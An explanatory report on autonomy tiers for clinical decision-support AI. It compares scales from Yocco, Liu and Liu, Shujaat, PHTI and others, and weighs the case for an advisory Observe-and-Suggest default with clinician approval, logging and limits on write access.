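# Autonomy tiers for AI and the Observe-and-Suggest default in clinical decision support

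## What autonomy tiers are and where clinical decision support sits on them

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient, to help with prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Examples include a pop-up warning that two prescribed drugs interact, a score that estimates a patient's risk of stroke, and a language model that reads the patient's record and recommends a different dose. These tools only advise the clinician. Newer systems can also fill in the order, write to the patient or change the dose, and the hospitals that buy them have to decide how much of this to allow.

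Autonomy tiers are a way to record that decision. Each tier defines what an AI system may do before a person must act. On the lowest tier, the system presents its output to a person and takes no action itself. On the highest, it acts within set limits and reports afterwards.

One policy built on these tiers holds that clinical AI should start on the lowest, Observe-and-Suggest. This tier would be the default, so it would apply unless someone showed good reason to use another. A stronger version of the policy adds a legal claim, that Observe-and-Suggest should count as the standard of care, which is the level of care the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. A clinician who falls short of that standard and harms a patient as a result can be liable for malpractice.

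### Four modes from product design

The name "Observe-and-Suggest" comes from software design. Its earliest known use is in *Beyond Generative*, a January 2026 article in Smashing Magazine, a publication for web designers and developers. Victor Yocco, a user-experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, wrote it for design and product teams whose software was turning into agents (AI systems that plan and carry out steps toward a goal). The article sorts what these agents do into four modes.

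In Observe-and-Suggest, the agent only analyzes data streams and flags anomalies or opportunities. Yocco's example is an agent that detects a spike in a server's processor load and alerts the engineer on call. In Plan-and-Propose, the agent submits a complete multi-step plan for review. For the same spike, it might propose starting two more server instances, restarting the load balancer and archiving old logs, and the engineer reads the plan and clicks a button to approve it. In Act-with-Confirmation, the agent prepares everything and waits for a person to confirm the last step. For example, a recruiting agent drafts five interview invitations, finds free times and creates the calendar events, then the recruiter presses "Send All". In Act-Autonomously, the agent carries out tasks within preset boundaries, and the person sees a history of what it did.

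Yocco also describes how each of the four modes would handle the same problem, an interviewer double-booked for two o'clock. In the lowest mode, a warning appears on the recruiter's dashboard. In the next, the agent recommends moving the interview to Thursday at ten, explains that this displaces the interviewer's meeting with a manager, and leaves the recruiter to judge the reasoning. In the confirmation mode, the agent prepares the emails and calendar entries, and the recruiter approves them with one click. In the autonomous mode, the agent applies a rule the company set earlier (candidate interviews take priority over internal meetings), moves the meeting, sends the notices, and logs the change.

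Yocco adapted the modes from the levels of driving automation but writes that they work independently, although they often look like a progression. The same person might let an agent run their calendar but only make suggestions where money is involved. A month later, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco turned the modes into an "Autonomy Dial", a setting the user adjusts for each type of task. For instance, a user could let the agent dispute charges under $50 without asking but insist on reviewing anything larger.

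Medicine hardly comes up in either article. Yocco mentions patient safety only once, as something a wrong decision can put at risk, and some of the advice would be odd in a clinic. For example, Yocco measures an autonomous agent's performance by counting an action as accepted if nobody reverses it within a set window, such as 24 hours. That seems fine for a rescheduled meeting, but a patient on the wrong dose may notice nothing for much longer than a day, and the clinician may not have looked.

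Yocco's phrase comes from product design and does not quite fit clinical decision support. It is unclear how it entered discussion of clinical AI, and no guideline, regulation or clinical paper is known to use it. Clinical writers often describe the same arrangement, but they call it advisory, assistive or simply decision support. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of an online guide to AI governance for academic medical centers, is typical. It opens by drawing a safety boundary between a system that suggests a course of action and one that executes it, but never uses Yocco's phrase.

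### What counts as a suggestion

Yocco's lowest mode, Observe-and-Suggest, covers less than its name implies. The agent "points to a problem" but doesn't generate a complex plan. The February article puts this more bluntly, saying that a user who picks this setting hears about issues and opportunities "but the agent will never propose a plan".

An alert that a patient's potassium is too high fits that description, but a recommendation to stop one drug, start another at a stated dose and repeat the blood test in a week does not, because it is a plan that someone has to review. Under this strict reading, much existing CDS belongs in Plan-and-Propose, as does most of what a clinician would want from a language model. A strict Observe-and-Suggest default would therefore rule out treatment recommendations, which people who favor that default for decision support are unlikely to intend.

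Observe-and-Suggest makes sense as the clinical default only if the term is defined more widely, to cover any system that sends all its output to a clinician and takes no other action. Under this definition, which the rest of this report uses, a flag, a risk score, a diagnosis, a recommended drug and a complete treatment plan all count as suggestions.

The change moves the border with Plan-and-Propose. In Yocco's version the border depends on what the output contains. In the wider version it depends on what the clinician's "yes" sets off. A doctor who agrees with a recommendation under Observe-and-Suggest still has to write the prescription and book the test. Under Plan-and-Propose, approval works as an instruction, and the system goes on to carry out the plan. (Yocco's own buttons read this way. One is labeled "Approve Plan" and another, in the follow-up article, "Proceed with this Plan".)

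Two scales made for medicine put the border in the same place. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of medical language models, defines its level L2, decision support, as patient-specific recommendations from a system that does not plan tasks, call other software or change the record. A clinician must review the advice and decide. The survey also notes a drawback, that clinicians have to turn text into orders themselves.

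*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) sets out the newest scale, which is specific to CDS and has five levels. A system at A0 only informs, and one at A1 advises. At A2 it executes an action once a human has confirmed it, at A3 it acts on delegated authority within set bounds, and at A4 it manages care autonomously and adapts as it does so. The two most important steps are from A1 to A2, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary, and from A2 to A3, the delegation boundary. At A2, the system prepares an action that is ready to run, but a clinician must explicitly authorize it for that case before the system releases it. From A3 onward, the system may act without anyone authorizing the particular case at the time.

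Observe-and-Suggest in the wider sense covers only A0 and A1. Software that fills in an order and leaves it for the doctor to sign therefore falls outside it, even though the doctor still decides. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives a current example in "Chart with Art", a feature from the health-records company Epic that can query clinical data on its own and prefill order sets. In Yocco's vocabulary, such a tool is Act-with-Confirmation, two tiers above Observe-and-Suggest, though a hospital could easily classify it as decision support.

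### Where the levels came from

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long graded automation. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the practice to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 drew up a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this into a model with types of automation as well as levels. The types correspond to stages of a task: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each stage can be automated to a different level, from none to full.

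Suppose a CDS program collects a patient's blood-pressure readings, works out the trend and picks a drug. It has fully automated three of the four stages and none of the last, which is the stage an autonomy tier mostly describes. An Observe-and-Suggest system can therefore still involve a lot of automation. The clinician decides, but may be choosing among options that software selected from data that software filtered.

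The best-known descendant is J3016, the standard for driving automation from the engineering body SAE. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) summarizes the standard as having six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and separating driver assistance from conditional automation (where the human must be able to take over) and from full automation within defined operating limits. Clinical scales have also borrowed the standard's concept of an operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which a system is supposed to work. Liu, Saxena and Asthana cite the SAE levels as evidence that a scale of this kind can serve as a basis for regulation in a field where mistakes kill people.

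Medicine adopted autonomy tiers partly through surgical robotics. Shujaat describes a six-level scale for medical robots, from machines under a surgeon's remote control to fully autonomous ones. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) draws on both driving and surgical robotics for a three-level scale of medical agents: assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous.

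### What different scales measure

Two autonomy scales can both run from 1 to 5 but grade different things, so carrying a number from one to the other leads to mistakes. In clinical AI, people can confuse at least three quantities: the role left to the user, the amount of work the machine does, and the clinical authority someone has delegated to it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who runs the work and uses the agent's help when needed. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. At level 3 the user is a consultant, and the agent leads but asks for the user's preferences and expert knowledge. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs a go-ahead in specified risky situations, and at level 5 the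 user is an observer. Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes work by experts, where errors have serious consequences and an absent user raises legal and accountability questions. That describes most of medicine fairly well. However, level 1 is broader than Observe-and-Suggest, because a level 1 agent may propose an action and then execute it once the user approves, which Liu and Liu would place at A2.

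Insurers in the United States track and pay for medical services through a code set called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). Since January 2022, an appendix to it has sorted AI products into three categories according to the work the software does. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022), written by people who helped develop the appendix, explains the categories. Assistive software detects something clinically relevant and leaves the analysis to the physician, as computer-aided detection does in medical imaging. Augmentative software analyzes or quantifies the data, for example by estimating from a CT scan how well blood flows through the coronary arteries, but a physician still interprets the result. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a physician's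 involvement at the time. The example in the code set is a retinal exam that detects eye disease in people with diabetes.

The autonomous category has three levels. At the lowest, the device offers a diagnosis or treatment options, which the physician can contest and must act on for anything to happen. This level is Observe-and-Suggest, even though it is classified as "autonomous". At the middle level, the device initiates the diagnosis or treatment and alerts the physician, who has a chance to reject or change it. At the highest level, the device proceeds unless a physician steps in on their own initiative.

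The mismatch arises because CPT codes exist so that insurers can value labor. The value of a physician's work depends on time, skill, mental effort, judgment and the stress of possible harm to the patient. When software does the interpreting, the physician does less of that work, regardless of who signs the order afterwards. Measuring the physician's work is sensible for setting a fee but nearly useless for deciding what a machine may do to a patient, because a system that advises on a drug and a system that changes the drug fall under the same heading.

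Shujaat's dentistry scale, published in June 2026, comes closest to measuring permission. Its six levels combine the system's ability to act, the human oversight it needs, its operating limits and the clinical risk, all of which relate to how much decision authority is delegated to the system. L0 involves no AI. L1 systems assist perception or save time, for instance by marking up a radiograph. L2 systems are advisory: they produce diagnostic probabilities, risk scores or draft treatment plans, which a clinician approves or rejects before anyone acts on them. L3 is the first level at which the system acts on the clinical environment. For example, a robotic implant system guides the drill along a path the dentist has approved, while the dentist watches and can interrupt. L4 systems plan and complete whole workflows within a validated domain. L5 is a hypothetical unit that screens and treats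 patients from start to finish, with people reviewing its work afterwards.

The most important break in this scale is between L2 and L3, near where Liu and Liu put their boundaries. However, Liu and Liu have a separate level for actions that the system prepares and a clinician must release, while Shujaat goes straight from advice to execution. Shujaat acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework empirically and that it did not come from a formal consensus process. Liu and Liu likewise say that independent researchers still need to check whether different people would classify the same system in the same way. These frameworks are proposals, and none has anything like the standing of the SAE levels.

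The table shows where each scale puts software that recommends a treatment for a clinician to decide on and carry out. It includes another scale from 0 to 5, from *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026).

| Scale | What it grades | Where "software recommends, clinician decides and acts" falls |
|---|---|---|
| Yocco | What the agent does before the user acts | Plan-and-Propose if read strictly; Observe-and-Suggest in the wider sense |
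| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 1 of 5, user as operator |
| Frank and colleagues | Work done by the machine | Autonomous, lowest of three levels |
| Shujaat | Delegated authority, with oversight and risk | L2 on a scale from 0 to 5, advisory |
| Liu and Liu | Authority to execute, and authorization case by case | A1 on a scale from 0 to 4, advisory |
| *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* | What the model may do with its output | L2, decision support |
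| *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* | Division of decisions between AI and human | Level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, AI as a tool |
| Zhu and colleagues | Independence of the agent across a workflow | Level 1 of 3, assisted |

Sources use "autonomous" differently, which can make two true statements look contradictory. Zhu and colleagues judged in July 2026 that no current system fully reaches their top level, fully autonomous operation, yet the US code set has listed an "autonomous" retinal exam since 2022. Zhu and colleagues use the term for a system that runs an entire clinical workflow, from checking image quality through diagnosis and reporting to scheduling the follow-up. In the code set, it describes a device that interprets one kind of image without a doctor's help.

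### One drug through every tier

High blood pressure is a good test case because treating it involves many small decisions about one or two drugs over months. In February 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US nonprofit that evaluates digital health products, published a report on a workshop about autonomous care. The report includes a table of four autonomy levels for treating high blood pressure: 1 (assistive), 2 (semi-autonomous), 3 (supervised autonomy) and 4 (full autonomy).

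A hypothetical patient takes a low dose of one drug and measures their blood pressure at home. Their readings have stayed too high for three weeks.

Under Observe-and-Suggest, the software might only display the trend, which is PHTI's level 1, and the clinician reviews the data and decides whether to change the medication. Or the software might recommend a higher dose. The doctor reads the recommendation, perhaps remembers that this patient felt dizzy on a higher dose last year, and either writes a new prescription or leaves the dose unchanged. If the doctor never opens the message, the patient's blood pressure stays high, because a recommendation can help or harm the patient only if someone acts on it.

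Under Plan-and-Propose, the system proposes a course of treatment that it is ready to carry out. The plan might be to raise the dose now, order a blood test in two weeks, look at the readings again after a month and add a second drug if they are still high. The doctor judges the strategy and approves the whole course once, and the system then places each order when it is due. Some of the steps will happen weeks later, when the patient's condition may have changed.

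Under Act-with-Confirmation, the AI has already written the new prescription, addressed it to the pharmacy, and drafted a message to the patient. One click sends both. The doctor's decision may be the same as under Observe-and-Suggest, but agreeing is now easier than disagreeing. Under Observe-and-Suggest, following the recommendation takes work and ignoring it takes none.

PHTI's table has a single level for nearly all of this. At level 2, the AI recommends a medication change or escalates out-of-range readings, and a clinician must approve. A text recommendation, a plan and a staged prescription would all fit that description. This affects how to read the evidence. PHTI reports that randomized trials of assistive and semi-autonomous tools have shown better adherence to treatment guidelines and modest reductions in blood pressure. These results support keeping a clinician's approval in the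 process. But as a group, the trials don't show whether the clinician should write the order or only release it, which is the choice an Observe-and-Suggest default would settle.

Under Act-Autonomously, the system tells the patient to take the higher dose, and the doctor finds out from a log or a summary. PHTI's level 3 is one form of this. The AI instructs patients to change their dose according to an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. PHTI says this level is limited in practice, with some pilots of autonomous coaching programs that lowered blood pressure. At level 4, the AI starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician oversight. PHTI calls this level hypothetical and says no product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) operates without oversight. Level 4 also goes beyond Yocco's highest mode, in which a person is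 expected to at least review the history.

One common design fits none of the four tiers neatly. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a paper on managing chronic disease with an AI agent, describes software that handles each action the agent proposes in one of three ways. The software executes an operational action by itself if the risk is low, the agent's confidence is high, the patient resembles those the system already covers, and the limits on consent and contact frequency allow it. It holds an action for a clinician's decision if the risk is high, the confidence is low, or the patient is unusual. For actions between these extremes, it shows the clinician a recommended decision and carries it out if the clinician does not respond within a set time.

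That middle outcome, a veto window, is best treated as a cautious kind of Act-Autonomously rather than a form of Act-with-Confirmation, even if the product is marketed as having a human in the loop. A doctor can see the change beforehand and stop it, but nobody has to confirm it, so it goes ahead even if the doctor is on leave. Liu and Liu's test is whether a clinician authorized this action for this patient. A doctor who stays silent has not, so the system is past the delegation boundary. Frank and colleagues also rank "acts unless overridden" as a higher level of autonomy than "offers options" in their billing categories.

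### Functions, products and capability

Besides choosing doses, a product that manages blood pressure may send reminders to take a reading, answer questions about how to fit the cuff, flag a dangerous value and book a visit. Hardly anyone would want a doctor to approve each reminder. A product therefore often has no single tier, and it is better to assign a tier to each function.

Most of the recent clinical scales explicitly classify something narrower than a device. Shujaat classifies functions, because one dental system can perceive, plan and execute at different levels, and because the same level carries different risks in different tasks. For example, software that stages the movements of an orthodontic aligner can correct itself later, unlike software that cuts bone. Liu and Liu classify each combination of task and action within the workflow where a hospital uses it. *Learning to Compress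 Time-to-Control* classifies individual actions, so the same agent might act alone for one patient and wait for a clinician for another.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* shows what this looks like as hospital policy, in a table that assigns a type of approval to each kind of action. An agent may read the record without human approval, and human review is optional when it routes a message to a clinical queue. A draft message to a patient needs a clinician's attestation. Medication list changes and clinical orders need explicit approval every time. Prior authorization requests to insurers fall in between, with review optional for low-risk cases. According to the chapter, these requests carry more risk than their administrative character suggests, because an error reaches an outside organization before anyone looks at it.

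A low autonomy tier does not make a function safe, because permission and risk are separate. Liu and colleagues score AI agents on twelve dimensions of risk, and a top score on any one of them puts the agent in the highest risk class. Using regulated data gets a top score, so a read-only CDS tool that draws on regulated patient records can be low on autonomy and high on risk. Advice can also cause harm through the person who follows it. Shujaat lists automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong, among the risks of the advisory level, where the software cannot act.

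Autonomy is also separate from capability, though people tend to call a system "more autonomous" when they mean that it is better. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They keep the model, tools, environment and request the same and change only the user's role. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports while the user runs the research. At level 3, the agent draws up a research plan and carries it out, checking with the user along the way. The agent's ability is the same at both levels, so the difference must come from a decision by its developers. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act intentionally and depends partly on the tools available. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision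 has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

The blood-pressure levels also show that a higher tier doesn't require a more capable AI. At PHTI's level 3, the highest that anyone has tried in practice, the AI follows an approved algorithm, which could be a fairly simple protocol. A far more capable language model might work at the lower Observe-and-Suggest tier, where it reads the patient's whole history, weighs kidney function against side effects and writes a recommendation that a specialist would admire.

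Better models therefore do not move a clinical function up a tier by themselves. Somebody has to decide to move it, and scale developers disagree about whether moving up is the goal. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and say that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate, while PHTI holds that AI will not deliver its full value in hypertension care without progress toward levels 3 and 4.

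## The case for Observe-and-Suggest as the clinical default

Doctors' organizations are the main defenders of keeping clinical AI in an advisory role. None is known to use the term Observe-and-Suggest, and some of their demands are looser than that tier and others are stricter.

### What the professional bodies ask for

The American Medical Association uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence". The World Medical Association also prefers this term because it presents software as an extension of a doctor's expertise, with the physician making the final decision.

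The AMA's central rule requires any clinical decision influenced by AI to have specified points at which a qualified human steps in, meaning a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The more harm a decision could do, the earlier in the care plan the physician should apply their own judgment. "With few exceptions", there should be someone in the loop who is "capable of intervening or overriding the output". *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution for the AMA's private-practice section, reprints the full wording.

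This rule permits more than Observe-and-Suggest does. It allows Act-with-Confirmation, since a doctor can override a prescription that software has already filled in. It might also allow a veto window, since the doctor can intervene while the window is open. Another clause lets AI write records and messages on a physician's behalf if the physician consents and does the final review.

In June 2026 the AMA's delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". They do not appear to have ruled out autonomy altogether, because at the same meeting they told the AMA to seek legislation setting conditions for autonomous and semiautonomous tools, as Henry reported in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (2026). Such tools would have to work within a physician-led team at the treating physician's direction, respect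 continuity of care, have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective, and comply with the relevant regulations and AMA policy.

The AMA's autumn statements also support both sides. In October it issued a framework for AI agents that makes authority depend on proof, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. In November it issued a policy on physician licensing, which AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* sums up as "Not AI".

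The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the 70 boards that license and discipline US doctors. Its delegates adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) as policy in April 2024. Law360, a legal news service, quotes the federation as calling "failure to apply human judgment to any output of AI" a violation of a physician's professional duties. That duty binds a doctor who receives the output, but it does little to constrain a system that deals with the patient directly. The workgroup announced in *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) will address that gap by drafting recommendations for state boards, with particular emphasis on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision.

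*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health treats risk management as a continuous governance task, not a single technical review. That demand continues after a hospital switches a system on and applies at every tier. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, comes closer to choosing a tier. It asks, in the *Quick Look* summary of its 2024 policy, that predictive AI "complement, not replace" physicians' decisions.

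### The argument in steps

Put together from these statements and from clinical writing on AI, the case for the default runs roughly like this:

1. The clinician knows things about the patient that the system does not.
2. A licensed person must answer for the decision.
3. Some clinical acts are irreversible.
4. One model's error repeats across many patients.
5. Evidence that systems are safe at higher tiers is thin.
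6. Therefore a clinical system should start where it can only advise, and whoever wants it to do more should have to show that this is safe.

A clinician may know things about a patient that an algorithm doesn't. AMA chief executive John Whyte wants care "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) likewise makes physicians responsible for fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Abdelqader and colleagues open with a case in which an algorithm pages a nurse at 2 a.m. about possible sepsis, its third such alert of the shift. The nurse can see that the patient has no fever and looks well, but the algorithm may have only the chart to go on.

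However, the doctor on call may never have met the patient, and may have read one page of the records when a language model has read ten years of them. The clinician's advantage also shrinks if the software can ask questions. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes an article arguing that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five cognitive tasks, including gathering information from patients. So this reason is strong when the decision depends on what can be learned at the bedside or on the patient's own wishes, but weak for checking a dose against a kidney test.

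Someone has to answer for clinical decisions, and a medical board can discipline a doctor but not a model. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, writes that "no software application holds a medical license." But the person responsible doesn't have to approve every case. A physician can sign a protocol that nurses then follow for hundreds of patients, and remain responsible for it. AMA policy offers another way to assign responsibility, by requiring developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance.

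Observe-and-Suggest gives control of the decision to the clinician, who also carries the responsibility for it. Abdelqader and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, hospitals point to the vendor's certification, and the clinician signs the order. However the courts treat this arrangement, a clinician who expects to take the blame has good reason to insist on making the decision.

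Some treatments can't be quickly undone. A blood thinner, for example, keeps working after the doctor realizes it was a mistake. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, therefore want explicit clinical approval for high-impact decisions. Their sketch of a treatment-planning agent also includes real-time warnings about recommendations such as a blood thinner for someone with recent bleeding. Requiring approval gives a clinician a chance to catch an error before anyone acts on it.

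Irreversibility is a reason to require approval for particular acts, but not to apply the same tier to everything in medicine. A mistaken appointment reminder does little damage, and a doctor can reverse many dose changes a week later. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as when treatment for sepsis starts hours late.

A flaw in a clinical AI model can harm more patients than one careless doctor because it can spread to every hospital that installs the model. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Abdelqader and colleagues report that when researchers tested it at a large academic center, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations.

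The model only raised alerts, so staff could ignore the false ones, though they lost time and grew more distrustful. If it had ordered antibiotics by itself, patients would have received them because of false alarms. The best reason for the default is probably that the same bad model does much less damage on the lowest tier.

However, a clinician's review does not stop every repeated error. US health systems used another algorithm to decide which patients should get extra help managing their care. Its developers had trained it to predict future costs as a stand-in for future needs. Black patients had incurred lower costs than other patients who were just as ill, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm selected too few of them. A doctor looking at one patient's score can't see this bias, so monitoring has to detect it by comparing groups.

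The evidence for clinical AI is thin. Most FDA clearances of AI devices rested on retrospective studies at a single site, according to an analysis that Abdelqader and colleagues cite. They also cite a review that rated almost all of 232 COVID-19 prediction models at high or unclear risk of bias. In a report for the June meeting, the AMA's science council called the full effect of AI on patient outcomes undetermined.

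Little of this evidence is specific to higher tiers. The evidence on advisory tools is just as thin, and much of it concerns models older than today's language models. This lack of evidence favors the lowest tier only because a person can still stop a bad output there before it reaches the patient. Good trials could eliminate this reason, but not the one about licenses.

### Why the burden of proof falls on whoever wants more

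These reasons support a rule for cases where nobody is sure whether a system would do harm if it could act, but they do not prove that any particular system would.

Suppose a hospital puts the probability that a system is safe enough to act on its own in some function at *p*. If the system is safe and the hospital holds it back, patients lose a benefit, *W*. If the system is unsafe and the hospital lets it act, patients suffer a harm, *G*. Granting autonomy is the better bet only when *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which works out as:

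*p* > *G* / (*G* + *W*)

If wrongly granting autonomy and wrongly withholding it are equally harmful, the hospital needs to be more than 50% sure that autonomy is warranted. If wrongly granting it is nine times as harmful, the hospital needs to be more than 90% sure. For appointment reminders, the harm from wrongly granting autonomy, *G*, is tiny, so modest evidence is enough for a hospital to let the software act. For starting chemotherapy, *G* is so large that the hospital should be close to certain.

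The two mistakes also differ in how easily a hospital can discover them. When a system is wrongly limited to recommendations, staff can compare those recommendations with what the doctors did and how the patients fared. After a year the hospital may have the evidence to let the system act. A hospital that wrongly lets a system act may find out from injured patients, and by then it has no independent decisions by doctors to compare with the system's.

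Staff are likely to file an incident report when an automatic dose is wrong, but nobody files one when a patient's blood pressure stays high for three extra months. Unless someone reviews the default, the hospital will miss the harm from these delays and underestimate *W*.

### A default, a minimum and a ceiling

People who want clinicians to stay in charge often run together three claims that need different support.

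The AMA's October position, that AI must earn its authority, is a default that evidence can overturn one function at a time.

Apart from its "few exceptions", the AMA's demand for a human who can override the model is close to a minimum safeguard for every system on every tier. Such a minimum does not determine which tier a system should be on, because a system that acts alone could still have an off switch and a physician responsible for it.

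A permanent ceiling rules out the higher tiers no matter how good the evidence becomes. In March 2026, Tyroch's resolution proposed model legislation that would set such a ceiling by declaring that AI will not serve as "a prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". The conditions that AMA delegates adopted three months later were milder. Public Citizen also wants a ceiling that bars AI from independently practicing medicine.

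The five reasons make a good case for a default. Accountability and irreversibility also support some minimum safeguards, such as a named person responsible for each system and approval for acts that nobody can reverse. The five reasons provide very little support for a ceiling, because most of them weaken as systems improve and trials accumulate. Someone who wants a ceiling needs a reason that would hold even for a system that never made a mistake.

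Some defenders of Observe-and-Suggest make claims about what medicine is for, which accuracy figures cannot settle. In the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Philip Bernard, who chairs the association's committee on health technology and AI, predicts "the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship" if autonomous agents replace physicians' decisions. Whyte told Axios that the practice of medicine is "an art" and doubted that simply performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing it. These claims seem more persuasive for a cancer diagnosis than for the tenth renewal of a blood-pressure prescription.

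The same campaign can contain more than one of these claims. In July 2026, 11 organizations urged the FSMB to push state boards to oppose AI systems that renew prescriptions. Utah was going ahead with a pilot even though its medical licensing board had called for a suspension. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) asks for this opposition "pending further review" of legality, safety and accountability, which makes the request a default, although Public Citizen's own principle is a ceiling. The AMA's November policy against licensing AI as a physician limits AI's legal status, but does not by itself settle what AI may do under a physician's direction.

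### What the tier requires in practice

A hospital that adopts Observe-and-Suggest needs a system that shows the basis and uncertainty of its output, cannot write to orders or records, and logs what the clinician decided.

Dinc and Ardic give an example of output a doctor can check. A 72-year-old has chest pain, an unclear heart tracing and raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The agent lists possible causes, including a blocked coronary artery, a clot in the lungs and a tear in the aorta. It retrieves the guidelines, points out missing results, attaches a confidence estimate and flags conflicting findings. A doctor who learns that nobody has run the blood test for clots can order it, whereas the words "lung clot likely" alone would give the doctor nothing to check. The AMA's June policy similarly calls for physicians to have enough information to judge a recommendation,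 which may include the data sources and a grade for the strength of the evidence.

A confidence estimate helps only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 patients it assigns a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. Abdelqader and colleagues warn that developers often neglect calibration. A badly calibrated estimate may be worse than none, because clinicians can take it as a reason to stop thinking about the case.

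Without write access, the system can still search the record, retrieve guidelines and run calculations, all of which Dinc and Ardic count among an agent's controlled actions. It cannot place an order or fill one in for signature, so the doctor has to type the order and will sometimes mistype it. The hospital should enforce the ban on write access through the software's permissions, not just through instructions that the model may fail to follow.

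The log should record what the system recommended and whether the clinician followed, changed or overrode it, preferably with a reason. It should also include recommendations that nobody opened, or the hospital cannot tell rejection from neglect. AMA policy already calls for documentation in the medical record when AI directly affects a patient's care. Dinc and Ardic would also monitor how often clinicians override the system and how many alerts they receive. A low override rate could mean that the advice is excellent or that automation bias has set in, so the hospital needs to connect the log to patient outcomes.

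Seattle Children's Hospital has a tool that works much like this, called Pathway Assistant, which it built with Google on treatment pathways its clinicians had developed over 30 years (Wicklund, 2025, *AI Can Diagnose, Prescribe, and Decide. Is it Time to Replace Clinicians?*). A doctor might type that a five-year-old has a fever, a cough and vomiting. The tool recommends a test, and after the doctor runs it and enters the result, the tool suggests a possible diagnosis and a drug. It then prompts for the child's weight and calculates the dose. Only clinicians act on these suggestions. They review and sign off on the output and remain responsible for every decision.

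### Sorting tasks by traffic light

Even with a default, hospitals have to decide how closely to supervise each advisory tool. Abdelqader and colleagues proposed a simple three-zone scheme for this in August 2026.

| Zone | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Patient-education drafts, chart summaries, administrative letters, a doctor's own brainstorming about diagnoses | Standard professional review |
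| Yellow | Risk alerts, diagnostic suggestions, imaging prioritization, treatment prompts, drafts of messages to patients | Local validation, mandatory human review, audit trails, monitoring by subgroup, error reporting |
| Red | Autonomous diagnosis, autonomous prescribing, unsupervised triage, high-stakes decisions on unvalidated tools | Avoid without formal evidence and governance |

The red zone begins roughly where Observe-and-Suggest ends, though formal evidence and governance can allow a tool to go beyond that default. The zones are based on risk, so they do not match the tiers exactly. An unvalidated tool that influences a high-stakes decision is red even if it only gives advice. So is any deployment that moves liability onto clinicians without giving them meaningful control. A hospital that makes doctors sign off on far more output than they have time to read could be an example.

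Imaging prioritization is a mismatch in the other direction. Software that moves a scan with a suspected lung clot to the top of the radiologist's list has already acted, and another patient's scan waits longer. A radiologist still reads both scans, which is presumably why the task is yellow, but nobody approved the new order. A strict Observe-and-Suggest policy would require the software to flag the scan without reordering the list, which would lose most of the benefit.

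The border between green and yellow is also unclear. A list of possible diagnoses is green when a doctor asks for it as private brainstorming, but a diagnostic suggestion that the hospital's system presents as a conclusion is yellow, even if the wording is identical. Hospitals will have to decide for themselves where to draw the line between the two.

### When waiting does harm

Waiting for a clinician is not always the safe option, although the discussion so far has mostly treated it that way. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, Hodges (2026) raises this objection for the whole health system, arguing that the supply of US physicians is tightening while demand grows, creating an urgent need for AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case.

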